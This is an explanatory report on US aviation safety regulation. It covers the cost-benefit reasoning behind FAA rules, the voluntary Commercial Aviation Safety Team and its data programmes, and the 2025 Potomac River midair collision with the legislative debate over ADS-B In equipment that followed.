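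Michael Huerta, a former head of the FAA, told The Air Current that the public sees safety as a yes-or-no decision, and that taking this view to its extreme would leave no aviation industry. The cargo figures illustrate his point. At $6.2 million per life, covering cargo airlines would have to save about 73 people to justify its $452 million cost, but the FAA's higher estimate of the benefits is equivalent to saving fewer than two. Costly rules can also lead people to take greater risks. For example, if infants needed their own tickets, some families might drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

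However, cargo airlines would not necessarily spend the money they save on other safety measures. The argument about limited resources applies better to the FAA's staff, who have less time for other rules when they work on one that does little good.

### Possible remedies

In a break-even analysis, regulators calculate how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. The FAA calculated that the passenger limits would justify their cost by preventing one crash with 61 people on board, and in 2014 it put the break-even point at 85 lives saved over ten years. This method does not assume that past crashes predict future ones, but someone still has to judge whether the rule could plausibly prevent that much harm. The cargo limits would have to prevent 14 to 22 ordinary crashes in ten years, or one that killed about 70 people on the ground. A crash that deadly on the ground is possible,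 but supporters would need to show that it is likely enough to justify the cost.

Analysts could also count precursor events, meaning accidents that could have killed many people but didn't. In 2009 tired pilots bounced a World Airways jet on landing in Baltimore with 168 soldiers on board. The aircraft was a write-off, but only one person was severely injured. If such a landing had a 1-in-20 chance of killing all the soldiers, the expected loss of life would be valued at about $52 million, compared with about $2 million if the chance were 1 in 500. Counting these events adds information that a count of deaths leaves out, but the result depends heavily on a probability that is hard to estimate.

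The NTSB proposed a related change in 2016, when it wanted the FAA to require flight recorders in more small aircraft. The FAA had said it could not estimate how many lives the extra data would save. The board asked the FAA to count the benefit of fixing hazards that investigators could not have found or understood without recorders. One example was a Cessna Caravan that crashed near Moscow in 2005. Russia required recorders in such aircraft, and the data confirmed that the published minimum speeds for icing conditions were too low. Investigators had reached incomplete conclusions about several earlier Caravan crashes.

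Congress can bypass the cost-benefit test, but it does not always choose well. After the Colgan crash, it imposed a higher experience requirement that the NTSB had not recommended, and the FAA had to adopt it despite finding that it would not meaningfully improve safety. Extending the duty limits to cargo would be less risky because passenger airlines have worked under them since 2014. Congress would mainly be deciding whether cargo pilots should have the same protection as passenger pilots, even if it costs far more per life saved. A cost-benefit analysis cannot settle that question of fairness.

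## The Commercial Aviation Safety Team: voluntary action based on data

Airlines and manufacturers can also make flying safer without waiting for a rule. Since 1997 they have done much of this through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary group in which they, the FAA and the unions study safety data and agree on changes. They can act on a hazard before it kills anyone, and their changes don't have to pass the government's cost-benefit test. The FAA reports an 83 per cent fall in the risk of dying on a US airline flight between 1998 and 2008, and gives CAST part of the credit.

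### Origin in the crashes of 1996

President Clinton announced a commission on aviation safety and security on 25 July 1996, eight days after TWA Flight 800 exploded. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the fatal accident rate in US commercial aviation at 0.3 per million departures. The rate had dropped sharply between 1950 and 1970 but had been flat for the two decades since. Traffic was growing, so a flat rate would mean more crashes. GAO later warned that fatal airline accidents could rise to nine a year by 2007.

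The commission called on government and industry to cut the rate by 80 per cent within ten years. According to AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006), many people scoffed at the goal, and in 1997 there was little agreement on which improvements should come first or who should pay for them.

The commission expected partnerships to work faster than regulation. One of its examples was Boeing, which had just agreed to modify the rudders on hundreds of 737s without waiting for an order. The commission thought Boeing would modify many of the planes before the government could complete a rule. It still wanted the government to use its full authority against companies that would not cooperate.

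It also recognised that a good safety record makes new rules hard to justify, and recommended that cost alone should not decide whether the FAA adopts one. This recommendation had limited effect and did not last as long as the idea of partnership. In 2011, the FAA excluded cargo pilots from the fatigue limits because of cost.

Fatal accidents therefore prompted even the main proactive programme in US aviation. The fullest account of CAST, by an FAA analyst who took part in its work, appeared in AeroSafety World (2007). He counted 13 major fatal accidents at US airlines between July 1994 and January 1997, with 841 deaths. It was already visible in 1990 that the accident rate had stopped falling, but the commission came only after these crashes.

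### Members and consensus

CAST grew out of a group that the FAA, NASA, manufacturers and airlines formed in 1997. They soon brought in the Department of Defense, the air traffic controllers' union and the pilots' unions. One co-chair comes from government and the other from industry. Each member organization sends senior officials who can commit it to specific actions. CAST decides by consensus, and all members must support the measures they agree on. Discussions are confidential, and nobody may pass on another member's data without permission.

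In an early report on approach and landing accidents, the FAA argued that CAST's recommendations would carry particular weight because all the main parties would have developed, reviewed and approved them. Involving these parties also addressed the 1997 disagreement over priorities and money, because the organisations that would have to pay for a measure helped to choose it.

CAST avoids the government's cost-benefit test because Executive Order 12866 applies to regulations. An airline can change its own training without a proposed rule, comment period or White House review. CAST still looks for a good "return on safety" before it commits money, and it can start with the measures that prevent the most deaths per dollar.

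CAST estimated that its measures would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and reduce the cost of accidents by more than $670 million a year, a return of about $16 for every dollar spent. The FAA's fuel tank inerting rule returned about 65 cents per dollar. The comparison somewhat favors CAST because its savings depend on its own estimate of how many accidents it prevents, but choosing cheap measures first would give it a higher return anyway.

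### From accident reports to safety enhancements

CAST started with the three types of accident that killed the most people: flying a sound aircraft into the ground, accidents during approach and landing, and loss of control in flight. For each type it went through the same steps:

1. An analysis team takes well-documented accidents and writes out the sequence of events in each.
2. The team lists everything that someone did wrong or failed to do, including problems that the official investigators did not mention.
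3. It proposes interventions for each problem and scores how effective each would be.
4. A second team checks whether the interventions are feasible. It asks whether the technology works, whether someone can pay for it, whether it fits into normal operations, whether it can be ready in time, whether it can avoid a lengthy rulemaking, and whether the public will accept it.
5. This team combines the best interventions into a few projects, which CAST calls safety enhancements. Each has a plan that specifies who will do what, by when and at what cost.
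6. A permanent measurement group ranks the projects, tracks how far members have carried them out, and estimates how much risk they have removed.

Most proposals disappear or merge with others along the way, as the figures in AeroSafety World show:

| Type of accident | Interventions proposed | Resulting projects |
|---|---|---|
| Flight into terrain | 106 | 8 |
| Approach and landing | 192 | 5 |
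| Loss of control | 292 | 11 |
| Turbulence | 30 | 4 |
| Runway incursions | 22 | 7 |

By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects, some of which addressed other hazards. Many of the projects concerned training and standard procedures, which airlines can change fairly quickly.

CAST's work on turbulence is evidence that aviation also acts on hazards that rarely kill. Turbulence had killed four people in 50 years, but it caused the largest share of serious injuries, many of them to flight attendants. CAST began its turbulence projects in 2003, and according to AeroSafety World, they appear to have reduced the number of turbulence accidents.

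To estimate the effect of an enhancement, the measurement group weights each past accident by its severity. It then judges how likely the enhancement would have been to prevent the accident, and allows for how many aircraft or airlines have adopted it. The calculation is roughly:

share of risk removed = sum of (severity × chance of prevention × share of fleet covered) / sum of severities

One measure of an accident's severity is the full planeload. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives a total of 13.9 planeloads for 65 accidents at US airlines, so the average accident killed about a fifth of the people on board.

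Suppose the record contains one terrain crash and one loss-of-control crash that each killed everyone on board, and a runway accident that killed a tenth of those on board. The severities, measured as the share of people on board who died, add up to 2.1. A device that would prevent 95 per cent of terrain crashes, and no other accidents, removes 0.95 × 0.95 / 2.1, or 43 per cent, of the total risk once 95 per cent of the fleet has it. When only a fifth of the fleet has it, it removes 9 per cent. The weak point of this calculation is the chance of prevention, which experts have to judge.

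### Terrain warnings

The best-documented enhancement deals with controlled flight into terrain, in which a qualified crew flies a properly working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without realising the danger. When CAST first met, such crashes caused more deaths in commercial aviation than any other type of accident, according to *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), the FAA's final report to CAST on the project.

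The ground proximity warnings that the FAA had required since the 1970s had already reduced these crashes, but they alerted pilots only when impact was imminent. The newer system, TAWS, compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map to detect high ground ahead. In January 1997 the government released a military terrain database that helped make this possible for civil aircraft.

CAST's first analysis team studied ten terrain crashes from several countries. The FAA separately commissioned two studies from the Volpe Center. In one, the center examined the flight paths of 13 terrain crashes between 1985 and 1997. Potter reports that a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the crashes analysed in the two Volpe studies.

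In March 2000 the FAA required TAWS on turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats, with a final deadline of March 2005. By 2006 at least 95 per cent of people on US airline flights were on aeroplanes equipped with it. If TAWS prevents 95 per cent of terrain crashes, it had removed about 90 per cent of the risk (0.95 × 0.95). The actual record was better, as no US-registered aeroplane with TAWS had yet had such a crash. The business aviation association NBAA (2026) credited TAWS with a 98 per cent fall in airline terrain crashes, but said business aviation remained at risk. It was surveying pilots to learn what affects whether they comply with the alerts, which suggests that the equipment needs good training to go with it.

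The adoption of terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) was a great success, but it is poor evidence for voluntary action alone. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, the NTSB asked the FAA in 1996 to study the equipment and require it if it worked. In February 1997 the White House commission urged airlines to install it, and some were already doing so. CAST's analysis team started only that autumn, and the FAA eventually made TAWS compulsory. CAST may have helped by getting the airlines to agree on the priority. The rule took about four years from the NTSB's recommendation, compared with more than seven for cockpit voice recorders.

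### Did CAST reach its goal?

Three different figures describe the result of CAST's first ten years, and they don't measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 73 per cent | CAST's estimate of the risk its measures had removed by September 2007 |
| About 65 per cent | Fall in the rate of fatal accidents over the ten years to September 2007 |
| 83 per cent | Fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008, according to the FAA |

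The first comes from AeroSafety World and the second from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). Only the second uses the commission's measure, the rate of fatal accidents. CAST's slides in an ICAO meeting paper state the original goal in terms of that rate and use fatality risk only for the later goal. In 2007 a mechanic fell to his death while closing the door of a chartered 737 in Mississippi. That was a fatal accident, but it adds almost nothing to fatality risk, which is based on the share of people on board who die. Fatality risk is arguably the better guide for passengers, but US airlines fell short of the goal as the commission had written it.

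The 65 per cent figure may itself be too high. The newspaper reported one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures in 1997 and one in about 4.5 million in 2007, so the rate fell by less than 60 per cent.

The size of the fall depends even more on the baseline. Defense Daily's *Fatal U.S. Airline Accident Rate Plunges* counts 16 fatal accidents and 800 deaths at US airlines in the fiscal years 1994 to 1996. The goal used three-year averages, so the comparison began with an unusually bad period, and the rate would probably have fallen without any changes. The starting rate of one accident in 2 million departures is 0.5 per million, whereas the commission had given a rate of 0.3. If 0.3 was correct, the fall to one in 4.5 million was only about 26 per cent. The two starting figures may cover different kinds of flight, so the true fall could well be larger. CAST's own calculations used accidents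 from 1987 onward, which reduces the problem.

### Other reasons for the fall

In a document published by NHTSA (2016), the FAA credits the 83 per cent fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Engines had become so reliable that a pilot could spend a whole career without seeing one fail. The FAA had also made some important improvements compulsory, including TAWS and fire protection in cargo holds. In *Safer Skies* (2003), the Air Line Pilots Association, a member of CAST, listed CAST's work as only one of several possible explanations for the better record.

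Airlines abroad improved by about as much. William Voss of the Flight Safety Foundation calculated that the 1996 accident rate would have produced 30 major accidents worldwide in 2006, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. There were 11, or 63 per cent fewer. This suggests that much of the US improvement would have happened without CAST, although the comparison is imperfect because CAST's work also reached other countries. China had committed to 27 of CAST's enhancements, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas had received training on approach and landing accidents through a partner group.

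The goal was also very demanding for a programme of this kind. GAO found in 2000 that the safety problems on the government's list accounted for over three-quarters of fatal airline accidents between 1988 and 1997. Even completely solving all of them would have cut the fatal accident rate by only about the amount the commission wanted.

The evidence that flying became safer is stronger than the evidence for any particular cause. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash between the Colgan accident in February 2009 and the collision near Reagan National in January 2025. If major crashes had still happened at random once every three years on average, the chance of such a gap would have been about 0.5 per cent. CAST probably contributed a lot, particularly through changes to training and procedures that no rule had required, but the 83 per cent figure covers everything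 that made flying safer in those years.

### Learning from flights that land safely

As crashes became rarer, CAST had less to learn from them. Hank Krakowski, a United Airlines executive who had co-chaired it, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that too few accidents were left to provide an effective sample. CAST had already begun to use incidents, starting with its team on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be.

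Airlines had meanwhile found a much larger source of information in data from ordinary flights. A flight data recorder stores details such as speed and height for investigators to use after a crash. US Airways copied the same data from its routine flights and looked for unusual patterns. It found that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply, so pilots were still adjusting flaps and power just before landing. Nearly all such approaches end safely, but the Flight Safety Foundation had found that they played a part in two-thirds of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents. The FAA changed the approach procedure, and the airport installed a system to guide aircraft down at the right angle.

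US Airways found the problem at Charlotte without a crash or pilot reports to point to it, so this is a clear case of proactive safety. At Reno, Nevada, airlines pooled their data and found that terrain warnings often sounded when there was no danger. Pilots who hear many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, so the airlines and the FAA worked on more precise flight paths that would keep aircraft farther from the mountains.

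Airlines and their staff had good reasons not to share such data. The White House commission had warned that people would not disclose mistakes if the information could get them fired, expose them to lawsuits or help the FAA punish them. Congress passed a law in 1996 that protects safety information from public disclosure when companies provide it voluntarily.

In 2007 the FAA started a shared system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Guzzetti (2013) explained in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* that ASIAS combines data from many sources to find risks that could lead to accidents. By 2013 it held confidential safety data covering 95 per cent of US airline operations. CAST uses ASIAS to look for hazards and to check whether its safety enhancements work. AVweb's *FAA Aims To Cut Commercial Accidents By Half* reported plans to add maintenance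 and air traffic data.

### Can ASIAS predict accidents?

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which Schiavo once led, has audited ASIAS twice. Congress ordered the first audit in the same 2010 law that required new fatigue limits after the Colgan crash. The office concluded in 2013 that the FAA had made significant progress but that its plans to predict risks were "still years away". In its second audit, in 2021, the office found that the FAA did not expect to fully integrate predictive capabilities until 2025, according to HSToday.

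The second audit also found that the FAA did not give its inspectors the national trends from ASIAS that could have helped them oversee airlines. Inspectors could use the non-confidential data, but few did, because they had no guidance on it and could get similar data elsewhere. The FAA agreed to act on all three of the auditors' recommendations.

In 2018 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, considered NASA's idea of a system that would continuously monitor the airspace and deal with safety problems before they became hazards. They found that the system still had to be built, according to Space Daily's *Challenges and research for an evolving aviation system* (2018). The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) added that the FAA's regulatory offices reflect the way aviation works today, which makes it difficult or even impossible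 for them to address transformative changes. Data from existing flights is similarly limited because it contains little about aircraft or operations that don't exist yet.

ASIAS has therefore mostly described risks, but a good description can be enough to act on. US Airways noticed a dangerous pattern at Charlotte and persuaded the FAA to change the procedure, without having to predict when an aircraft would crash. Air Freight News reported that there had been more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near Reagan National since 2021. Acting on that count would have helped more than a better forecast.

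### The goal for 2025

CAST's second goal was to halve the fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. FlightGlobal described this as reducing the chance of dying on a US airline flight from one in 113 million to one in 225 million. At the roughly 11.7 million flights a year implied by AeroSafety World's cost figures, the lower risk is equivalent to losing one full planeload every 19 years.

The Reagan National collision killed all 64 people on the airliner, so US airlines missed the goal on any average of actual deaths that includes the collision and covers less than about 19 years. They probably also missed the FAA's shorter-term target of fewer than 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board by September 2025. US airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so the collision alone comes to about 6.4 deaths per 100 million.

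A month before the collision, the same statistics would have looked excellent, even though the danger near the airport already existed. Deaths have become too rare to measure CAST's performance from year to year, which is another reason to use data from ordinary flights.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

By August 2025 the FAA and the industry had placed a new body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, above CAST and its counterparts for private aircraft and helicopters. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) describes a process in which companies submit possible hazards to a central registry, and the new body checks them, assigns each one to a team such as CAST, and tracks the team's response. This could help with hazards that involve several parts of aviation, such as airliners and helicopters sharing airspace.

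In 2026 the FAA also announced an office that would take over safety management work from five parts of the agency. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a Senate committee that the office replaced "fragmented and ineffective processes". He said it would report directly to him. Clearer responsibility should make the agency less likely to leave a known hazard unaddressed, but it is too early to judge the results.

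### Limits of voluntary action

The FAA acknowledges in its 2025 notice that the industry has "wide discretion" over whether to adopt CAST's enhancements. The FAA can apply some pressure, because its inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify. Under the system described in the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, an inspector can increase surveillance of an airline that has not. But an airline can consider a risk and still decide against the recommended change.

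Expensive measures may not get that far, because consensus gives each major member something close to a veto and CAST drops proposals that cost a lot for little extra safety. AeroSafety World defends dropping them on the grounds that resources are limited, a reasonable argument that the FAA also makes when it refuses a rule. But voluntary action works best when safety measures are cheap or also save money. It is a poor substitute for a rule when a measure would be worthwhile for society but expensive for airlines, as with fuel tank inerting, which Airbus and several airlines opposed.

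Some improvements also depend on government spending. In July 2007 a United aircraft took a wrong turn onto a runway in Fort Lauderdale and came within 100 feet of a Delta aircraft that was due to land there. The NTSB wanted warnings to go directly to pilots, because a controller could take several seconds to see an alarm and tell them. The FAA was still testing runway lights for this purpose at Dallas-Fort Worth, although CAST's runway team had already recommended technology to make pilots more aware of other traffic on the ground.

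Outsiders can see little of how CAST's members behave. The FAA's proposal would indefinitely protect information about which companies had adopted an enhancement, how, and with what results. It would let the FAA publish summaries without names, and would not protect evidence of crimes or reckless conduct. The FAA argues that companies would otherwise stop sharing information, and that unverified reports could mislead the public.

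This argument is strong for pilots' reports and raw flight data, since ASIAS could hardly function without them, but weaker for the record of which airlines have adopted a measure. Publishing that record would not reveal any pilot's mistakes, and it would put pressure on airlines that had done nothing. The FAA would reply that airlines might then refuse to report their progress, since that reporting is also voluntary.

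Secrecy also makes CAST's decisions harder to correct. The pilots' lawsuit over the fatigue rule exposed a large error in the FAA's published figures. If CAST rejects a measure because of a similar error, people outside the group are unlikely to find out.

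## The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport: warnings in the data

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on board died. In the 39 months to December 2024, radar had recorded more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport, but the FAA did not routinely count them.

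### A helicopter route under an approach path

Helicopters crossing Washington followed routes that the FAA had charted. Route 4 ran along the east bank of the Potomac, under the approach to the airport's runway 33, and helicopters there had to stay at or below 200 feet. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet directly over the bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glidepath. The gap shrank farther out over the river, and the FAA had not defined how close to the bank helicopter pilots had to stay. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) notes that airline pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes.

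With so little room, safety depended on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. The pilots in the 1956 Grand Canyon collision, which happened in daylight, had relied on much the same principle.

Flight 5342, from Wichita, was approaching runway 1 when the tower controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The helicopter was flying south for its pilot's annual night vision goggle evaluation. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33. The crew's radio reception was poor, and the cockpit recorder did not pick up the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. Five airliners were approaching from the south in the dark, so he may have been looking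 at the wrong one.

Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller again asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had the jet in sight. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so a helicopter at the 200-foot limit would have passed less than 80 feet below the jet.

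One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. In her Senate testimony as NTSB chair, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) counted 29 radio transmissions between him and the aircraft he was handling in the last two minutes before the collision. Helicopter and airliner crews used different frequencies and could not hear each other. Homendy also said that visual separation had worked so often that controllers came to expect it to, which made a failure harder to notice.

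### The missing equipment

The jet had TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that Congress required after Cerritos. TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend when a plane is below about 900 feet, to avoid distracting pilots close to the ground. The crew therefore got only a traffic warning, 19 seconds before the collision.

ADS-B is a newer technology that uses satellite positioning. ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In equipment receives other aircraft's positions and can show them to the pilots. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most busy airspace since 2020, with exemptions for sensitive government flights. It does not require ADS-B In, and the jet had only ADS-B Out.

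In the Associated Press report *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, Funk (2026) wrote that the helicopter flew without ADS-B Out because of security concerns. The NTSB instead found that the transponder was switched on but had been set up wrongly at installation, so it did not broadcast ADS-B. The board concluded that a working broadcast would not have helped the airline crew, because they had no equipment to receive it.

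In a simulation that the NTSB (2026) described in a news release, ADS-B In with audible alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The receiver could have detected the helicopter even though it was not broadcasting, because ground stations can relay the radar positions of such aircraft. The alerts would have given the helicopter's direction and distance and indicated that it was below the jet, whereas the warning the crew received 19 seconds before the collision gave little indication of where to look. The crew might still not have found the helicopter's lights against the city, but they would have had three times as long to try.

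### The probable cause

The board approved its conclusions on 27 January 2026. It made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army, and its final report contains 75 findings.

The board listed the FAA's failures first, blaming the agency for placing the helicopter route close to an approach path, for its "failure to regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data", and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also blamed the whole air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The other causes it listed were the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the tower team's high workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong.

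The Army's investigation, released in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

### How many close encounters?

The NTSB asked every organisation involved for its records. The main figures, all for the area around the airport, are these:

| Record | Period | Type of event | Number | Average per month |
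|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data analysed by ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 |
| Same | Same | Within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 |
| Same | Same | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 |
| FAA flight-path records | January 2018 to February 2025 | Within 1,000 feet, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | 4,067 | 65.6 |
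| Same | Same | Within 500 feet, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | 348 | 5.6 |
| Airline flight recorders | 2021 to 2024 | TCAS traffic warning caused by a helicopter | 5,328 | 111 |
| Same | Same | TCAS instruction to climb, descend or level off | 78 | 1.6 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close call with a helicopter | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | Close call with a helicopter | 90 | 0.7 |
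| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | Near miss near the airport | 0 | 0 |

The monthly averages for the flight-path records imply about 62 months of data, but the dates given span 86 months, so some months are probably missing.

The best-known figure, 15,214 encounters within a nautical mile, is the least alarming. A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, and controllers may let aircraft pass much closer than that when one pilot can see the other aircraft. The 85 encounters within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically are more worrying. They happened about once every two weeks, in a place where the published route left a vertical gap of at most 75 feet.

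A rough calculation shows how seriously the FAA should have taken the 85 close calls in 39 months, or about 26 a year. If one in 500 led to a collision, there would be one collision every 19 years. At $14.2 million per life, 67 deaths amount to a loss of about $950 million, or $50 million a year over 19 years. If the chance were ten times smaller, the expected loss would still be $5 million a year, and redrawing a few miles of helicopter route probably costs less than that. Both probabilities are guesses, but they suggest that the FAA didn't need a precise estimate to justify changing the route.

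The records also showed that helicopters often flew too high. Between January 2024 and the day after the collision, 523 helicopter flights used the northern part of Route 4, where the accident happened, and 260 of them exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

Pilots had reported close encounters with helicopters. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported to NASA's public database that a helicopter had been about 300 feet below his aircraft on the approach to runway 19, and that controllers had not mentioned it. He suggested timing the approaches so that airplanes and helicopters did not cross paths. Another pilot, landing on runway 33, reported that a helicopter had confirmed seeing the airplane and then seemed to turn into its path.

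### Who held the records

No organisation saw all of this. Airlines had their own pilots' reports and flight data, and could request combined figures from ASIAS. PSA Airlines, which operated Flight 5342 for American, waited three to six months for its data to appear there. PSA also did not require its pilots to report traffic warnings from TCAS, the only kind it gives at low altitude. The airline knew Reagan National was one of its most complex airports, but worried mainly about mistakes on the ground.

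The pilots' and controllers' unions helped review safety reports, but neither had identified a raised collision risk at the airport. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but none with the military, which made 79 per cent of helicopter flights near the airport. The Army could not see the confidential civilian reports, and its own system contained nothing about the area.

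The FAA was in the best position to see the danger, because it held the radar data, flight-path records and controllers' reports, and ran ASIAS. TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are near the ground, where Route 4 crossed the approach. Comparing airports by how often TCAS gave these instructions would therefore have been falsely reassuring. The rate near Reagan National was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which ranked the airport 114th out of 257. ASIAS had identified some risk near bridges farther from the runways, where airliners were high enough for the instructions to work. Traffic warnings work at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save them in the data that ASIAS receives.

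### Not collecting, not analysing, not acting

The Army had no programme to monitor helicopter flight data, although Pentagon policy required one. An Army official told the NTSB that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had declined to fund it. Army safety staff therefore did not know how often their pilots broke the altitude limit. Helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off a warning in an airliner, so they could not report it.

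Better Army records would have helped the Army train its pilots, but the FAA could have seen the danger without them because its radar tracked the helicopters whether or not anyone filed a report.

The FAA's main failure with the data was in how it analyzed them. It used its flight-path records mostly to study efficiency. Its software for detecting risky encounters sent individual cases to reviewers, but no one routinely looked for clusters. In 2022 the FAA started a process for investigating such clusters, then stopped it after three months to revise it. The agency also had no standard definition of a close encounter. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the presentation on safety data at the board's final meeting, Price (2026) noted that ASIAS's first estimates after the accident conflicted with later ones.

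The analysis was fairly easy, and the NTSB had enough figures to issue an urgent recommendation on 11 March 2025, 41 days after the collision. Before the crash, an analyst looking at hundreds of airports in 2023 might not have thought to compare airliners with helicopters at low altitude, but people at Reagan National had already pointed to this route.

A working group of local controllers and helicopter operators had proposed ways to make Route 4 safer, but the FAA did not adopt them. Price describes the group's work as largely informal, which may help explain why its proposals failed. An internal FAA check of the tower also recorded concerns about route conflicts, and staff feared retaliation if they raised safety problems. FAA rules called for annual reviews of helicopter route charts, but the agency had not regularly done them.

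The failure to act was the most serious of the three. Anyone with the two charts and the angle of the glidepath could have calculated the 75-foot gap, even without near-miss reports. The FAA had the power to close the route and did not need a cost-benefit test or lengthy rulemaking to do so, but it removed this part of Route 4 from the charts only on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision. This is nearly as clear an example of tombstone regulation as the DC-10 cargo door, although the warnings had reached the FAA in scattered pieces rather than as one formal recommendation to close the route.

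### Why the FAA required only ADS-B Out

In October 2007 the FAA proposed to require only ADS-B Out, because it had not identified ADS-B In as necessary for the safety and efficiency of the airspace. The NTSB disagreed in February 2008, saying that ADS-B In would make "an immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports.

In 2012 Congress sided with the board and passed a law directing the FAA to start writing a rule that would require ADS-B In by 2020 in the most crowded airspace and at the most crowded airports. The FAA planned to propose the rule by 2018 and finish it in 2022, but Congress repealed the requirement in 2018, before the FAA had issued anything.

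After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In on air tour and charter aircraft. The FAA said its existing requirements were adequate and refused in June 2023 and again on 6 November 2024, twelve weeks before the Potomac collision. At the NTSB's hearing in summer 2025, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In wherever it required ADS-B Out.

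Accepting the later recommendations would not have put the equipment on Flight 5342, because they did not cover scheduled airlines, so the change of position is a weaker example of tombstone regulation than it looks. The rule planned under the 2012 law might also have come too late. If the FAA had finished it in 2022 and allowed three years for compliance, as it did for cargo holds, the deadline would have fallen in 2025, probably after the collision. The 2007 decision mattered most. If the FAA had required both halves of ADS-B together, the jet would have had a receiver by 2020. Engineers completed the relevant technical standards in 2014, which would have left airlines six years to install it.

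Cost was probably not the main obstacle for airlines. Homendy told the Senate that American had spent about $50,000 per aircraft on retrofits, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. But a rule requiring them might not have clearly passed a cost-benefit test. At that price, equipping 7,000 airliners, about as many as the fuel tank reviews covered in 2001, would cost $350 million. The collisions at Cerritos and over the Potomac were 38 years apart. If ADS-B In prevented one collision like the Potomac one every 38 years, the benefit would average $25 million a year. Over 20 years, that has a present value of about $260 million at a discount rate of 7 per cent and $370 million at 3 per cent, so the rule would fail at the higher rate and barely pass at the lower one.

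This leaves out wrecked aircraft and smaller collisions, as well as the cost of equipping smaller planes. It also treats the chance of a collision as constant, although the radar data showed it was unusually high at one airport. The near misses were therefore evidence for installing the equipment as well as for closing the route.

### ROTOR, ALERT and the unfinished law

The collision was a focusing event, but it has not quickly led to a law. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the ROTOR Act in July 2025. It would require aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out to also carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and would limit the military's freedom to fly without broadcasting. The Senate passed it unanimously that December.

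Some House members objected to the cost. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transport committee, wanted to exempt private aircraft from some requirements, according to AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act*. The Pentagon, which had endorsed the bill in December, withdrew its support the day before the House vote in February 2026. In a statement quoted in Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*, it cited "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". Cruz and his Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, replied that the bill already made exceptions for certain classified flights. The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under the fast-track procedure.

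House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which covered more of the NTSB's recommendations but had weaker requirements for ADS-B In. The first version would have required the FAA to negotiate a rule with industry and allowed alternatives to built-in equipment, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. The NTSB said it could not support that version, but after amendments it accepted that the bill would address its recommendations.

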